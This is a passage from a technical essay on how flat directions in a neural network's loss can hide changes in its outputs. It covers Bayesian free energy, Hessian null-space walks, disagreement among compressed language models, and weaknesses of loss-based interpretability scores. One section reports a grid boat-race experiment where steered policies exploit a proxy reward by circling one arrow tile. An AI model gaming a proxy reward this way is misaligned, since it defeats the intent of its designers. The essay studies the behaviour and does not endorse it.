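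The volume definition still gives λ = 1/4 in this example, but the formulas linking λ to free energy and prediction error no longer hold. Lau and colleagues also need relatively finite variance to derive their free-energy formula.

### Two solutions that miss opposite ends

Nagayasu and Watanabe study models with several different best distributions. In their example the input x is uniform between −2 and 2. The true mean of the label rises in a straight line from 0 at x = −2 to 1 at x = −1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. The model's mean is a single sigmoid,

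σ(ax + b) = 1/(1 + e^(−ax−b)),

which can rise or fall but not both.

The best weights are (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71). The first pair gives a curve that rises from 0.07 at the left end, passes 0.5 near x = −1.5 and then stays close to 1 up to the right end, where the true value is 0. The second pair gives its mirror image. Each curve fits one slope and misses the other, and their expected losses are equal because the data are symmetric.

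A finite sample is never perfectly symmetric. Chance gives one solution a lower total training loss than the other, by an amount that grows as √n, and the posterior concentrates on the luckier one. The average free energy becomes

nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n,

apart from a bounded remainder. The coefficients λ̂ and m̂ average over the two solutions according to how often each wins. For two solutions,

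μ = √(Var[log p₁ − log p₂] / 2π),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they give to the same data point. The more their predictions differ, the larger μ becomes.

When two equally good solutions make different predictions, random variation in the sample, which contributes the √n term, can easily outweigh the preference commonly attributed to Bayesian learners for the solution with the lower learning coefficient λ. With label noise of 0.2, as in the simulation, numerical integration gives μ ≈ 1.8. At n = 600, the difference between the two solutions' training losses, summed over the sample, has a standard deviation of about 109. Lowering λ by 1 offsets a difference of only log 600, or about 6.4.

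If the loss has a regular large-sample expansion, the Bayesian prediction's expected loss on new data is about μ/(2√n) below L(w₀). The gain comes from averaging the two solutions' predictions, which does better than either alone when the sample leaves the posterior divided between them. The proportion of such samples shrinks as 1/√n.

For the simulation, Nagayasu and Watanabe computed the average free energy for n = 100 to 600 in steps of 100, using between 10,000 and 60,000 samples at each size. As n grew, the gap between simulation and formula stayed about the same, as expected if the remainder is bounded. The test covers a narrow range of n and a model with two weights. The prior, as printed, allows only positive a, which would exclude one of the two solutions and remove the √n term, so it is probably a misprint.

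The table below compares the three cases up to constant factors. The last column shows how far the expected loss on new data is from its large-sample limit.

| Best solutions | Term added to nL in the free energy | Its size at n = 1,000,000 | Difference in loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions hold | log n | 14 | 1/n |
| Watanabe's curve | n^(1/3) | 100 | n^(−2/3) |
| Two different distributions | n^(1/2) | 1,000 | n^(−1/2) |

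The two sigmoid solutions are isolated, bowl-shaped minima, each with λ = 1, and no path of constant loss joins them. The example therefore shows equal loss with different outputs, but not a flat direction in weight space. The proof covers cases with a finite number of best distributions. The two-input bottleneck has infinitely many, one for each angle of its line, so it also violates relatively finite variance, but the theorem does not cover it.

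Sampling also breaks ties along that circle. Suppose each training example is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and a sample of 10,000 contains 5,050 of the first and 4,950 of the second, an imbalance of one standard deviation. The total of half the squared errors is then 2,475 at 0° and 2,525 at 90°. With unit noise, the posterior density at 0° is e⁵⁰ times the density at 90°, even though the average training loss differs by only 0.005. A direction that is exactly flat in expected loss thus usually has a slight tilt in the training loss, which would fall within a loss tolerance but still show up in a Bayesian posterior.

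### Whether language models meet the conditions

Levine describes the variance condition as mild, in an introduction that assumes realizability. Lau and colleagues point out that relatively finite variance holds automatically when another network of the same architecture generates the labels, as in some of their experiments, but they say it is "unclear" whether the condition is reasonable for real data.

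Even with generated labels, the guarantee applies only to the global minimum. Near a local minimum with a higher loss, no weights can reproduce the truth, although weights elsewhere can, so the condition has to hold separately in that neighbourhood. This case matters because the coefficient of Lau and colleagues is local.

Work on language models often starts from similar assumptions. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines the learning coefficient for sequence models under unspecified technical hypotheses and assumes independent samples. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Their main theorem assumes that the truth is realizable, that the examples are independent, and that every outcome has at least some fixed positive probability. They call the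 independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and suggest treating each stretch of text that fills the model's context window as one data point. They cannot check their estimates against the true coefficient of a large transformer, because nobody knows it.

Exact realizability is hard to believe for text. A fixed network reading a limited window would have to exactly match every probability that arises from writers' knowledge and purposes. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, treats the true distribution as unrealizable when discussing deep learning, and adds that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

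Unrealizable data does not by itself mean that the conditions fail. Under squared error, a loss-flat direction that changes the outputs at a minimum requires a coincidence in the labels, and something similar probably holds for expected loss over natural text. If so, c and A are positive but may be very small, and the usual formulas may need more data than anyone has. In the parabola model above, with A = 1 − h, the w⁴ term governs the fit until n reaches about

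1/(8A³).

That is 1,000 examples for A = 0.05, 125,000 for A = 0.01 and 125 million for A = 0.001. With fewer examples, the model learns at roughly the slow rate of Watanabe's curve, even though it satisfies the condition.

Large datasets help to separate isolated solutions. If two solutions differ by Δ in expected loss per example, their total expected difference over n examples is nΔ, which eventually exceeds the difference due to chance, since that grows only as √n. With a billion independent stretches of text, a gap larger than about 1/30,000 of the standard deviation of the per-example difference is enough to distinguish them. Exact ties between isolated solutions are therefore less of a concern for language models than directions along which the loss hardly rises.

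All these results describe a Bayesian posterior, whereas language models are trained by gradient descent, which is often stopped before it converges. Levine lists as an open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches. Even if a language model's best possible weights all made the same predictions, the weights that training reaches could still be close to other weights with equal loss but different outputs.

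## What experiments on trained networks show

Few experiments move a trained network's weights while holding its loss fixed, which is the direct way to test whether its outputs can change. Others hold a related quantity fixed, such as the reward a policy earns or the accuracy of a compressed language model. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal loss, because two networks can get the same number of answers right and still have different losses.

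### Walking through a flat region

The null space of a Hessian is the set of directions that it maps to zero, which are the directions without curvature. Huang and colleagues designed Hessian Null Space Continuation to move a network's weights a long way in these directions. The method starts from a trained network, the anchor, and a fixed set of inputs, the probe set. Its behavioral loss is half the average squared distance between the moved network's outputs and the anchor's. Each round follows the loop from the first section: the method takes a short step in flat directions, restores the outputs by gradient descent, and updates the Hessian when needed. Most walks used between 6 and 15 restoration steps per round. If the loss still exceeds a ceiling after restoration, the method returns to the old weights and halves the flat step.

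The anchor reproduces its own outputs exactly, so the behavioral loss is zero there and its flat directions are output-flat.

A walk can follow a random flat direction, or a user can steer it toward a goal. To steer it, the user computes the gradient of the goal and multiplies its component along each Hessian eigenvector by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the eigenvalue and μ is a chosen cut-off. This halves a component with λ = μ and reduces one with λ = 99μ to one percent of its size.

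Restoration repairs only part of the drift. In one test with long steps along flat directions on a small memory network, the task loss ended at 6.6 times the anchor's value without restoration and 3.6 times with twelve restoration steps per round. Taking short steps preserved the outputs better than correcting the drift afterwards.

Most of the paper's walks change a network's internal workings while holding its outputs fixed, so they show neither compensating changes nor rare-input changes. An appendix compares these walks with walks that hold the task loss fixed instead.

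### Fixed loss compared with fixed outputs

The first comparison uses recurrent networks with 4,611 weights. Each network receives pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and must keep outputting the last pulse on each. Huang and colleagues ran two 300-step walks from each of four trained networks. One walk used the flat directions of the task loss, and the other used those of the behavioral loss. Both walks followed the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest, which is the worst case.

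The task-loss walk raised the task loss roughly tenfold, whereas the behavioral walk kept it within ten percent of its starting value. The difference came from the gradient that remained when training stopped. This gradient was small, between 0.002 and 0.01 in length, but part of it lay inside the supposedly flat directions. At each step, it changed the loss 100 to 1,000 times more than curvature did.

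The task-loss Hessian also had several hundred negative eigenvalues at every anchor, so the residual-curvature term outweighed the Gauss-Newton term in those directions. However, these networks had nearly fitted their targets. Training stopped once the mean squared error fell below 0.00005, and two networks with errors that small can have a root-mean-square output difference of at most about 0.014. The experiment shows that moving along a flat Hessian direction can change a trained network's loss, but it does not demonstrate a compensating change.

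The second comparison uses a vision transformer, an image classifier with 22 million weights, and a probe set of 512 labelled photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Three kinds of walk started from the same network. The first held all the raw scores fixed, the second held the cross-entropy on each image fixed, and the third held only the average cross-entropy fixed. All three were steered to make the network's internal representations less similar to those of the starting network, as measured by a score that is 1 when two representations have the same geometry. The table gives the share of probe images on which the network's top choice stayed the same after equal drops in that score.

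| Held fixed | Quantities held fixed | Drop of 0.2 | Drop of 0.4 | Drop of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raw scores | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 91.6% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Average loss | 1 | 83.1% | 81.1% | 79.3% |

At a drop of 0.2, the network changed its top choice on about 2 of the 512 images when the scores were fixed, 43 when each image's loss was fixed, and 87 when only the average loss was fixed. These three rows correspond to the three standards introduced at the start.

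Huang and colleagues say the predictions were lost because a walk can offset errors on some images with gains on others. That explanation fits the third row but not the second, where the loss on every image stays the same. In the second row, the network must have moved probability among the wrong classes. This can change its top choice only on images where the correct class has a probability of one half or less, since a class with more than half is always the top choice.

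The further changes in the third row are what one would expect from compensating changes, and 87 of the 512 images are too many for a rare-input change. Subtracting 43 from 87 doesn't measure compensation exactly, though, because the two walks took different routes through weight space.

Keeping the average loss constant is also easy here, because the network had not trained on these 512 images and so was not at a minimum of their average loss L. One way to hold L at its starting value L₀ is to minimize ½(L − L₀)². At the starting weights, its Hessian is ∇L∇Lᵀ, which has rank one, so all but one of the 22 million independent weight directions are flat. The result is therefore an example of first-order changes in loss that cancel across images, which almost any network allows away from a minimum. In this experiment, such changes added up to a new top choice on a sixth of the images.

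The loss did not stay equal on other images. On another 5,000 validation images, both kinds of loss-preserving walk reduced accuracy far more than the walk with fixed scores, which kept it within a few points of the anchor's.

Even holding a network's scores fixed on some inputs constrains its outputs on other inputs only loosely. A separate set of walks held the scores fixed on photographs of scenes and was steered by a similarity measure based on nearest neighbours. The final networks agreed with the anchor on about 85 percent of ordinary ImageNet images and about 60 percent of sketches.

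### Equal reward from different behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a network that chooses actions, to earn a high return, which is the total reward over an episode. Huang and colleagues steered policies toward actions unlike the anchor's while holding an estimate of the return fixed. The estimate averages, over recorded actions,

(new probability of the action / old probability) × (advantage of the action),

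where the advantage is how much better the action turned out than expected. A policy can keep this average constant by choosing better actions in some situations and worse ones in others.

In the first task, a simulated fly has to find the source of an odor that the wind carries. The anchor surges upwind when it detects the odor and sweeps back and forth across the wind after losing it. The steered policy instead moved to the edge of the plume and followed it smoothly. Across the same 240 starting conditions, it swept less often than the anchor and stayed farther from the plume's centre. The average return did not fall along the walk, and early on it rose, though gains on some trials may have offset losses on others.

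The two policies also generalized differently. When the wind turned by 45 degrees partway through an episode, the steered policy reached the source more than twice as often as the anchor. With a sparse plume or noisy wind, the steered policy sometimes succeeded, while the anchor failed every time. By step 20 of the walk, success rates had collapsed in every condition, so return was preserved only for a limited distance in that direction.

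The second task is a boat race on a small grid. The agent should travel clockwise around a track of eight tiles, four of which have arrows. It loses 1 point for every move and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. This reward is only a proxy for progress, because the agent can also collect it by stepping on and off the same arrow tile.

The two strategies earn the same number of points per move. A lap takes eight moves and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per move. Stepping on and off one arrow takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, also 0.5 per move. Changing the size of the reward would not break the tie, because both strategies enter an arrow tile on every second move. In a full episode of 200 moves, both earn about 100 points.

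Huang and colleagues trained ten policies from different random seeds on the true measure of progress, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then steered each policy away from its original actions while preserving the proxy return. The endpoints fell into two clusters. In the three most divergent cases, the agent moved back and forth around one arrow tile and made no net progress.

This walk preserved the proxy but not the return the policies had trained on, which fell to zero in those three cases. The policies' behavior changed while the measured reward stayed the same. This isn't a compensating change in the sense used here, because the two strategies earn about the same reward in each episode, so gains in some episodes don't have to cancel losses in others.

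Compensation is clearer in a third task, in which a simulated four-legged robot called Ant earns reward for running forward while staying upright. After 19 steps of steering, the average return over 30 starting positions was about the same as before, because gains from some positions offset losses from others. The returns from individual positions were uncorrelated with the original ones. The anchor walked in 25 of the 30 episodes and stood almost still in the rest. The steered policy walked in 27 but sometimes ended an episode early by rearing up too high.

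Because all these walks searched for divergence, they show that policies with similar return and different behavior exist near trained ones, but not how common such policies are. In the Ant experiment, random weight changes scaled to alter the actions as much as the walk did reduced the return by more than half. This suggests that most directions that changed behavior this much did not preserve the return, and the walk had to select the ones that did. Even with steering, only three of the ten boat-race policies ended up exploiting the proxy.

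### Removing low-curvature weights from a language model

An interpretability method might delete weight directions that look flat. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. The deletion affected some abilities far more than others.

A full Hessian for billions of weights is too large to compute, so they used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix W at a time. Over about 20 million tokens of text, they recorded the activations a that enter the matrix and the loss gradients g at its output. Averaging the products gives two smaller matrices,

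A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.

If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then the matrix uvᵀ is the same size as W and serves as one component of it. The approximate curvature along this component is λμ. A component therefore ranks low if its input pattern is weak on average, the loss is insensitive to its output pattern, or both.

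The edit keeps the highest-ranking components until their curvatures add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues of G are 3 and 1 and those of A are 4 and 1, their products give the four components curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which sum to 20. An edit that keeps 60 percent of the curvature keeps only the first component and deletes the other three.

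Merullo and colleagues calculated the gradients using labels sampled from the model's own predictions instead of the actual next tokens. The result approximates the Fisher information, which has no residual-curvature term, so the ranking measures how much the outputs change on average. A change that moved many outputs would therefore rank high even if its effects on the loss cancelled out, but a change that affected only rare inputs could still rank low.

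Such changes may appear in memorized text. Earlier studies found sharp loss curvature around individual memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that the sharp directions differ between examples, so the loss averaged over many examples is almost flat along each direction. The average loss remains curved along directions that many inputs share.

In the recitation test, the model was given 64 tokens of a training passage and passed if it continued with the next 48 exactly. A second test used famous historical quotes. The main edit kept 60 percent of the curvature in two of the weight matrices in each of three late layers. It was compared with two other methods: deleting components by singular value, which ignores curvature, and an existing method that trains a mask to forget chosen passages. Perplexity, measured here on held-out text, is the exponential of the average loss per token.

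| Edit to the 7-billion-weight model | Perplexity | Average loss | Training passages recited | Quotes recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.04 | 2.95 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Low-curvature components removed | 22.84 | 3.13 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Low singular values removed | 22.49 | 3.11 | 3.0% | 17.5% |
| Trained mask | 23.59 | 3.16 | 6.0% | 60.0% |

Removing the low-curvature components nearly eliminated exact recitation, but it also raised the average loss on held-out text by 0.18, or about 6 percent, so the edit did not keep the loss fixed. The held-out text would contain few of the memorized passages, so most of the rise probably reflects worse prediction of ordinary text. The edit changed the model's outputs moderately on most text and much more on memorized text.

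Exact recitation is a demanding measure, because a model that picked each token correctly with an independent probability of 0.93 would complete all 48 only about 3 percent of the time. But matching the edited model's continuations to the originals also took edits to 70 percent of the tokens on average, compared with 0.2 percent before the model was edited. Part of that difference comes from compounding errors, since every token after the first mistake follows a different text.

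Results for other abilities were between these extremes. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score on tests of logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86 percent on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, it repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

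The effect on fact recall depended on how common the fact was. Accuracy on frequent kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. On the rarest kinds, such as the chief executive of a company, it fell by as much as 78 percent of its original value. This pattern fits well with weight changes that mainly affect outputs on rare inputs. The arithmetic results fit less well, and Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorizes arithmetic problems or needs narrowly used directions to calculate precisely.

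The experiment is only limited evidence that low curvature in particular identifies memorization. Deleting components by singular value worked about as well on this model, with slightly lower perplexity. The team also chose which layers to edit by testing the effect on recitation. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on a smaller language model, where it reduced recitation of the quotes to 27.7 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for the singular value method.

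Removing low-curvature weight components also improved an image classifier that had been trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. The share of those images that the classifier assigned their random label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

The three edited language models in the table have average losses within 0.05 of one another, because Merullo and colleagues chose settings that gave similar perplexities. Yet one model recites 60 percent of the quotes, while the other two each recite about 17 percent. The average loss on general text barely reflects this difference, which concerns a narrow set of inputs. The three models were edited separately, however, and nobody showed that a path of constant loss connects them.

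### Disagreement along low-loss paths

Separately trained networks can often be connected by paths in weight space along which the training loss stays nearly constant, a property called mode connectivity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes paths along which the training loss stays essentially at zero while predictions on test points change. Weight symmetries alone cannot explain these changes, because they leave a network's outputs the same. The changes occur on inputs outside the training set, so they do not involve higher loss on some training examples offsetting lower loss on others.

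Theory predicts that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the directions that preserve the loss also preserve the outputs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) illustrates this with paths between pairs of networks that had learned to add numbers modulo 97. Along each path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85 percent. Any two networks on the same path can therefore give different answers on at most 0.3 percent of the examples used to measure accuracy. Ten repetitions gave similar results.

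When networks still make errors, the disagreement can be much larger. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) studied groups of networks that shared the early part of training and ended in one connected region of low loss. The networks in each group shared only a fraction of their correct predictions. Yunis compared only correct predictions, and the networks' losses were low but not equal. The weights of more than 300 copies of a small image classifier varied in about as many independent directions as the number of copies allowed, so the region was not a narrow valley. Averaging the weights of a group gave a network that performed better than the group's members.

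Experiments that compare separately trained models, without tracing a path between their weights, also find disagreement. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, models with similar accuracy, but not matched on loss, gave conflicting predictions on up to about half of the test inputs. This measure, called ambiguity, counts an input if any model in the set disagrees with the reference model, so it is higher than the disagreement between a typical pair. Ambiguity stopped growing once the allowed accuracy gap was moderate, which suggests that a few near-optimal models already contain most of the variety in predictions.

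### Compressed language models

Compression provides many more comparisons, because it changes a model's weights without aiming for any particular change in behavior. The most common kind is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced a count of flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of the quantized models stayed within one percent of their original accuracy, but under one 4-bit scheme, 8 to 16 percent of answers flipped on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On an easier test, 3 to 6 percent flipped, and larger models usually had fewer flips.

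Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split the flips into gains and losses. If V is the number of flips on a test of N questions and f is the fraction of them that are gains, then

new score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N.

If 50 of 1,000 answers change from wrong to right and 50 change from right to wrong, V is 100 and f is one half. A tenth of the answers have changed correctness, but the score stays the same because the changes cancel out, just as compensating changes leave the loss the same.

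Researchers used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities of quantized language models had moved from those of the originals. They tested 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Among the 17 Qwen copies closest to the original, the divergence had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed answers but 0.00 with the overall score. Among the 16 closest Devstral copies, the correlations were 0.55 and −0.24. The divergence therefore indicated how many answers had changed, but not whether the changes improved the score.

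They also tried perplexity, which comes closer to comparing loss. In the same groups, the change in average loss on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation with the overall score of 0.09 for Qwen and −0.25 for Devstral. Groups of 16 or 17 are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and the losses were close but not deliberately matched. When the team instead selected copies that scored at least 99 percent as high as the original, the distance still had no detectable relationship with quality.

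*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) finds the same pattern in compressed mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of their subnetworks. Task scores changed little overall, even though many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Together these studies give good evidence that newly right and newly wrong answers commonly offset each other in accuracy when compression is mild. They are weaker evidence about loss, since answers can flip after tiny changes in probability and stay the same after large ones.

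*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examines how much a model's outputs must change to flip its most likely next token. Felicio ran 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models on the same text as their originals and counted how often the most likely next token differed. This flip rate was close to the average total variation distance across positions, where the distance at each position is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The median ratio between the two was 1.05.

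For small changes, the flip rate (the share of positions where the top token changed) grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. At a divergence of 0.01, the top token changed at 1.3 to 5.7 percent of positions, depending on the model and the text. Reducing the divergence a hundredfold would reduce the flips only about tenfold, so the top token can change at a noticeable number of positions even when the average divergence seems negligible. At positions where the original model's top two tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it.

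These copies are useful because nobody designed them to disagree, and some came from adding random noise to the weights. But Felicio did not hold the loss fixed, so the flip rates measure how often weight changes alter outputs, whether or not the loss also changes.

One comparison in the study instead matched two methods of deleting weights by how much they changed the outputs of the language model Gemma-3-4B. On a set of mathematics problems, both methods changed its predictions by a KL divergence of 0.10, with nearly the same flip rate. The method that removes the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. The other, which also considers how strongly each weight's input is usually active, raised it by 4.8 points.

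## What interpretability methods based on loss flatness miss

Many interpretability methods change a network's weights or internal signals and watch the average loss to see which parts matter. The reasoning behind them runs in three steps:

1. A change along some weight direction leaves the average loss the same.
2. The change therefore leaves the network's outputs the same.
3. The direction therefore plays no part in what the network computes, and an explanation can ignore it.

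Under squared error, step 2 follows from step 1 when the network fits every label exactly, but it may not follow when errors remain. In the two-input bottleneck, for example, the loss is 0.25 at every angle of the line, but the angle determines which example the network reproduces. An explanation that ignored the angle would leave out the only difference between these networks.

Bushnaq and colleagues exempt networks that achieve the optimal loss from this objection. If "optimal" means the lowest loss the architecture can reach, the exemption is too broad, because the bottleneck is at its global minimum at every angle. It should apply only to networks that fit the training data perfectly.

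### Counting free directions

Researchers use the local learning coefficient λ to gauge how complex a trained network is. For the bottleneck with ten inputs and four hidden units, its value depends on whether λ is computed from the loss or from the outputs. At the loss minimum, the loss is flat along 40 of the network's 80 weight dimensions. In suitable coordinates, the rise in loss is the sum of squares of the other 40. To keep the rise below ε, each of those 40 coordinates must stay within about √ε of zero, so the volume of allowed weights shrinks as (√ε)⁴⁰ = ε²⁰, and λ is the exponent, 20.

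If the outputs, rather than the loss, must stay within the tolerance, then 64 coordinates must stay within about √ε, because only 16 dimensions preserve the outputs. The volume then shrinks as ε³², so λ = 32.

Doubling the coefficient gives an effective number of weights, which is 40 when measured from the loss and 64 when measured from the outputs. The loss-based count leaves out the 24 numbers that specify which four-dimensional subspace the network transmits, and therefore which inputs it reproduces well.

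With n inputs and k hidden units, the loss-based coefficient is kn/2 and the output-based coefficient is k(2n − k)/2. Their ratio is 2 − k/n, so in this family the loss-based count misses at most about half the effective weights. It can miss a larger share in other models. Suppose a model has one weight w, its outputs on two examples are cos w and sin w, and both labels are zero. The loss is 0.25 for every w, so λ = 0 and the loss-based count of effective weights is zero, even though w determines both outputs. The output-based coefficient is ½.

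The loss-based coefficient can also err in the other direction, by exceeding the output-based one. In the earlier model f = w² with label −1, the loss rises from its minimum as w², so the loss-based λ is ½. The squared change in the output is w⁴, so the output-based λ is only ¼. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the output-based coefficient is never lower, because keeping every output fixed is a stricter requirement than keeping the loss fixed. This holds for exact equality, but λ depends on how fast the volume of weights that nearly meet each requirement shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero.

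Some versions of the coefficient cover only part of a network or one kind of data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, vary the weights of one component, such as an attention head, while holding the rest fixed. They can also replace the training data with another distribution, such as computer code. To estimate the coefficient, they let the weights wander at random near their trained values, with a preference for low loss, and compute

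nβ × (average loss during the wandering − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of examples and β sets the strength of the preference. Only the average loss over examples enters this formula. If the wandering weights raise the loss on some examples and lower it equally on others, the estimate doesn't register the move.

The estimates are still informative. In a small language model, Wang and colleagues found low coefficients for attention heads that follow simple rules and high ones for heads that memorize many word combinations. Two heads that both continue repeated patterns had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Switching that head off most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with its higher coefficient on code.

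How much it helps to consider only some of the weights depends on which ones are chosen. The bottleneck's outputs are linear in the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed, and linear in the decoder weights when the encoder is fixed, so no cancellation is possible within either layer.

| Weights allowed to vary | Number of weights | λ from the loss | λ from the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 40 | 20 | 20 |
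| Decoder only | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 32 |

The count is correct when only one layer is free to vary. Freeing the second layer as well adds 12 to the output-based coefficient but nothing to the loss-based one. An attention head also contains matrices that multiply one another, so changes to them can cancel, as changes to the encoder and decoder can.

Restricting the data can separate examples whose losses offset each other, but the restricted coefficient's definition requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss on the restricted data. At 45°, the network is not at a minimum on one example alone, because turning the bottleneck's line lowers the loss on that example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are often not at a minimum, and they trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

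### Ranking weights by curvature

Near a minimum, a small weight change δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. A pruning method can use this formula to predict how much the loss will rise if it deletes a weight and adjusts the remaining ones, and then delete the weights with the smallest predicted increase.

In the two-input bottleneck at 45°, all four weights equal 0.71. If we delete the encoder and decoder weights for the second coordinate, the predicted increase in loss is zero, because the flat direction that turns the line toward 0° leads to weight settings where both are zero. A single straight step in that direction overshoots because the true path is curved, but a little more training brings the two remaining weights to 1 and the loss back to exactly 0.25.

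Deleting half the weights leaves the loss unchanged. Before the deletion, the network returns (0.5, 0.5) for both examples. Afterwards, it reproduces (1, 0) perfectly and returns zeros for (0, 1). If the Gauss-Newton term replaces the full Hessian in the formula for the loss increase, the predicted increase from the same deletion is 0.33, which is more than the entire training loss.

The choice of curvature therefore matters. The output-based curvature that Merullo and colleagues used avoids this error, but it can still understate the importance of components that affect few inputs. If a component has curvature c on a fraction p of inputs and none elsewhere, its average curvature is pc. A component that is crucial for one input in 10,000 therefore has the same average curvature as one with a ten-thousandth of that curvature on every input.

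The K-FAC approximation makes the ranking of such components worse, because it averages the squared strengths of the input pattern and the gradient separately and then multiplies the averages. Suppose both squared strengths are 100 on the same one token in a thousand and zero on every other token. The average of their product is 10, but the product of their averages is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. K-FAC therefore underestimates this component's curvature by a factor of 1,000, and the factor is larger for components that are used more rarely.

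Removing low-ranked components could do quite specific damage. On one hard exam, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while the computer science score stayed at about 26 percent.

### Scoring an explanation by average loss

Other methods leave the weights alone and replace part of the network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers then try to interpret. To check that the features capture what matters, researchers feed the reconstructed activations back into the original network and measure its loss. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these autoencoders, defines the usual score, loss recovered, as

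(L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig).

L_orig is the network's normal loss, L_rec is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss with the activations set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses an equivalent formula, and work such as *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses the score.

Each L is an average, so improvements on some tokens offset damage on others. How far this can go depends on how well the original network predicts. Let q be the true probabilities of the next token in some context, p the network's prediction, and p′ its prediction with the reconstruction. The expected loss then rises by

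KL(p‖p′) + Σ (q − p) log(p/p′),

where the sum runs over possible tokens. If the network's predictions are exactly right, q = p and the sum is zero, so the rise in loss equals the KL divergence. Otherwise the sum can cancel it. Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.7 and the network gives it 0.6. A reconstruction that moves the prediction to 0.79 leaves the expected loss at 0.632. It recovers 100 percent of the loss, but the KL divergence is 0.09.

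Nobody seems to have published a comparison that isolates this gap for real autoencoders. The closest work is *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which reports that the rise in cross-entropy and the KL divergence both follow a power law in the reconstruction error as the autoencoder grows at fixed sparsity. This is mild evidence that the two scores usually move together, but it is little evidence of how much cancellation occurs in a particular autoencoder.

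The same work shows a separate weakness of loss recovered. An autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent, but with its reconstructions GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The score is measured against setting activations to zero, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing them raised the loss by 10, for instance, a score of 98.2 percent would still leave a rise of 0.18.

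Training an autoencoder to match outputs also recovers loss. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a short final phase that penalized KL divergence from the original outputs. This reduced the remaining rise in cross-entropy by 20 to 50 percent. Results were mixed on tests of how useful the features were for interpretation, so lower KL divergence or cross-entropy does not guarantee a better explanation.

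Compressed language models give some idea of how much individual predictions can change without much change in the average loss. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* compares the log-probability of each token in Wikipedia text before and after quantization. The differences look like symmetric noise, which would leave perplexity unchanged whatever its size. This is slightly too strong, because if the original predictions are right, small changes with standard deviation σ raise the expected loss by about σ²/2. With σ = 0.1, a typical token's loss changes by 0.1 while the average rises by only 0.005. The KL divergence is also 0.005, so in this case it is no better than the average loss at revealing the changes to individual tokens.

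### False hypotheses with perfect scores

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which information each part of a network uses. It replaces internal activations with those from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right, then measures the loss. *Causal scrubbing* also reports its score as a percentage of loss recovered, but its baseline is the loss when the outputs are matched to randomly shuffled labels.

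A clear false positive appears in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. The task is to add up four numbers, three of them digits from 0 to 9 and the last either 1 or −1. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Under this hypothesis, the last number is interchangeable with one from any other input, and swapping it has three possible effects:

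- In half of the cases the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, 1 becomes −1, the output falls by 2, and the error vanishes.
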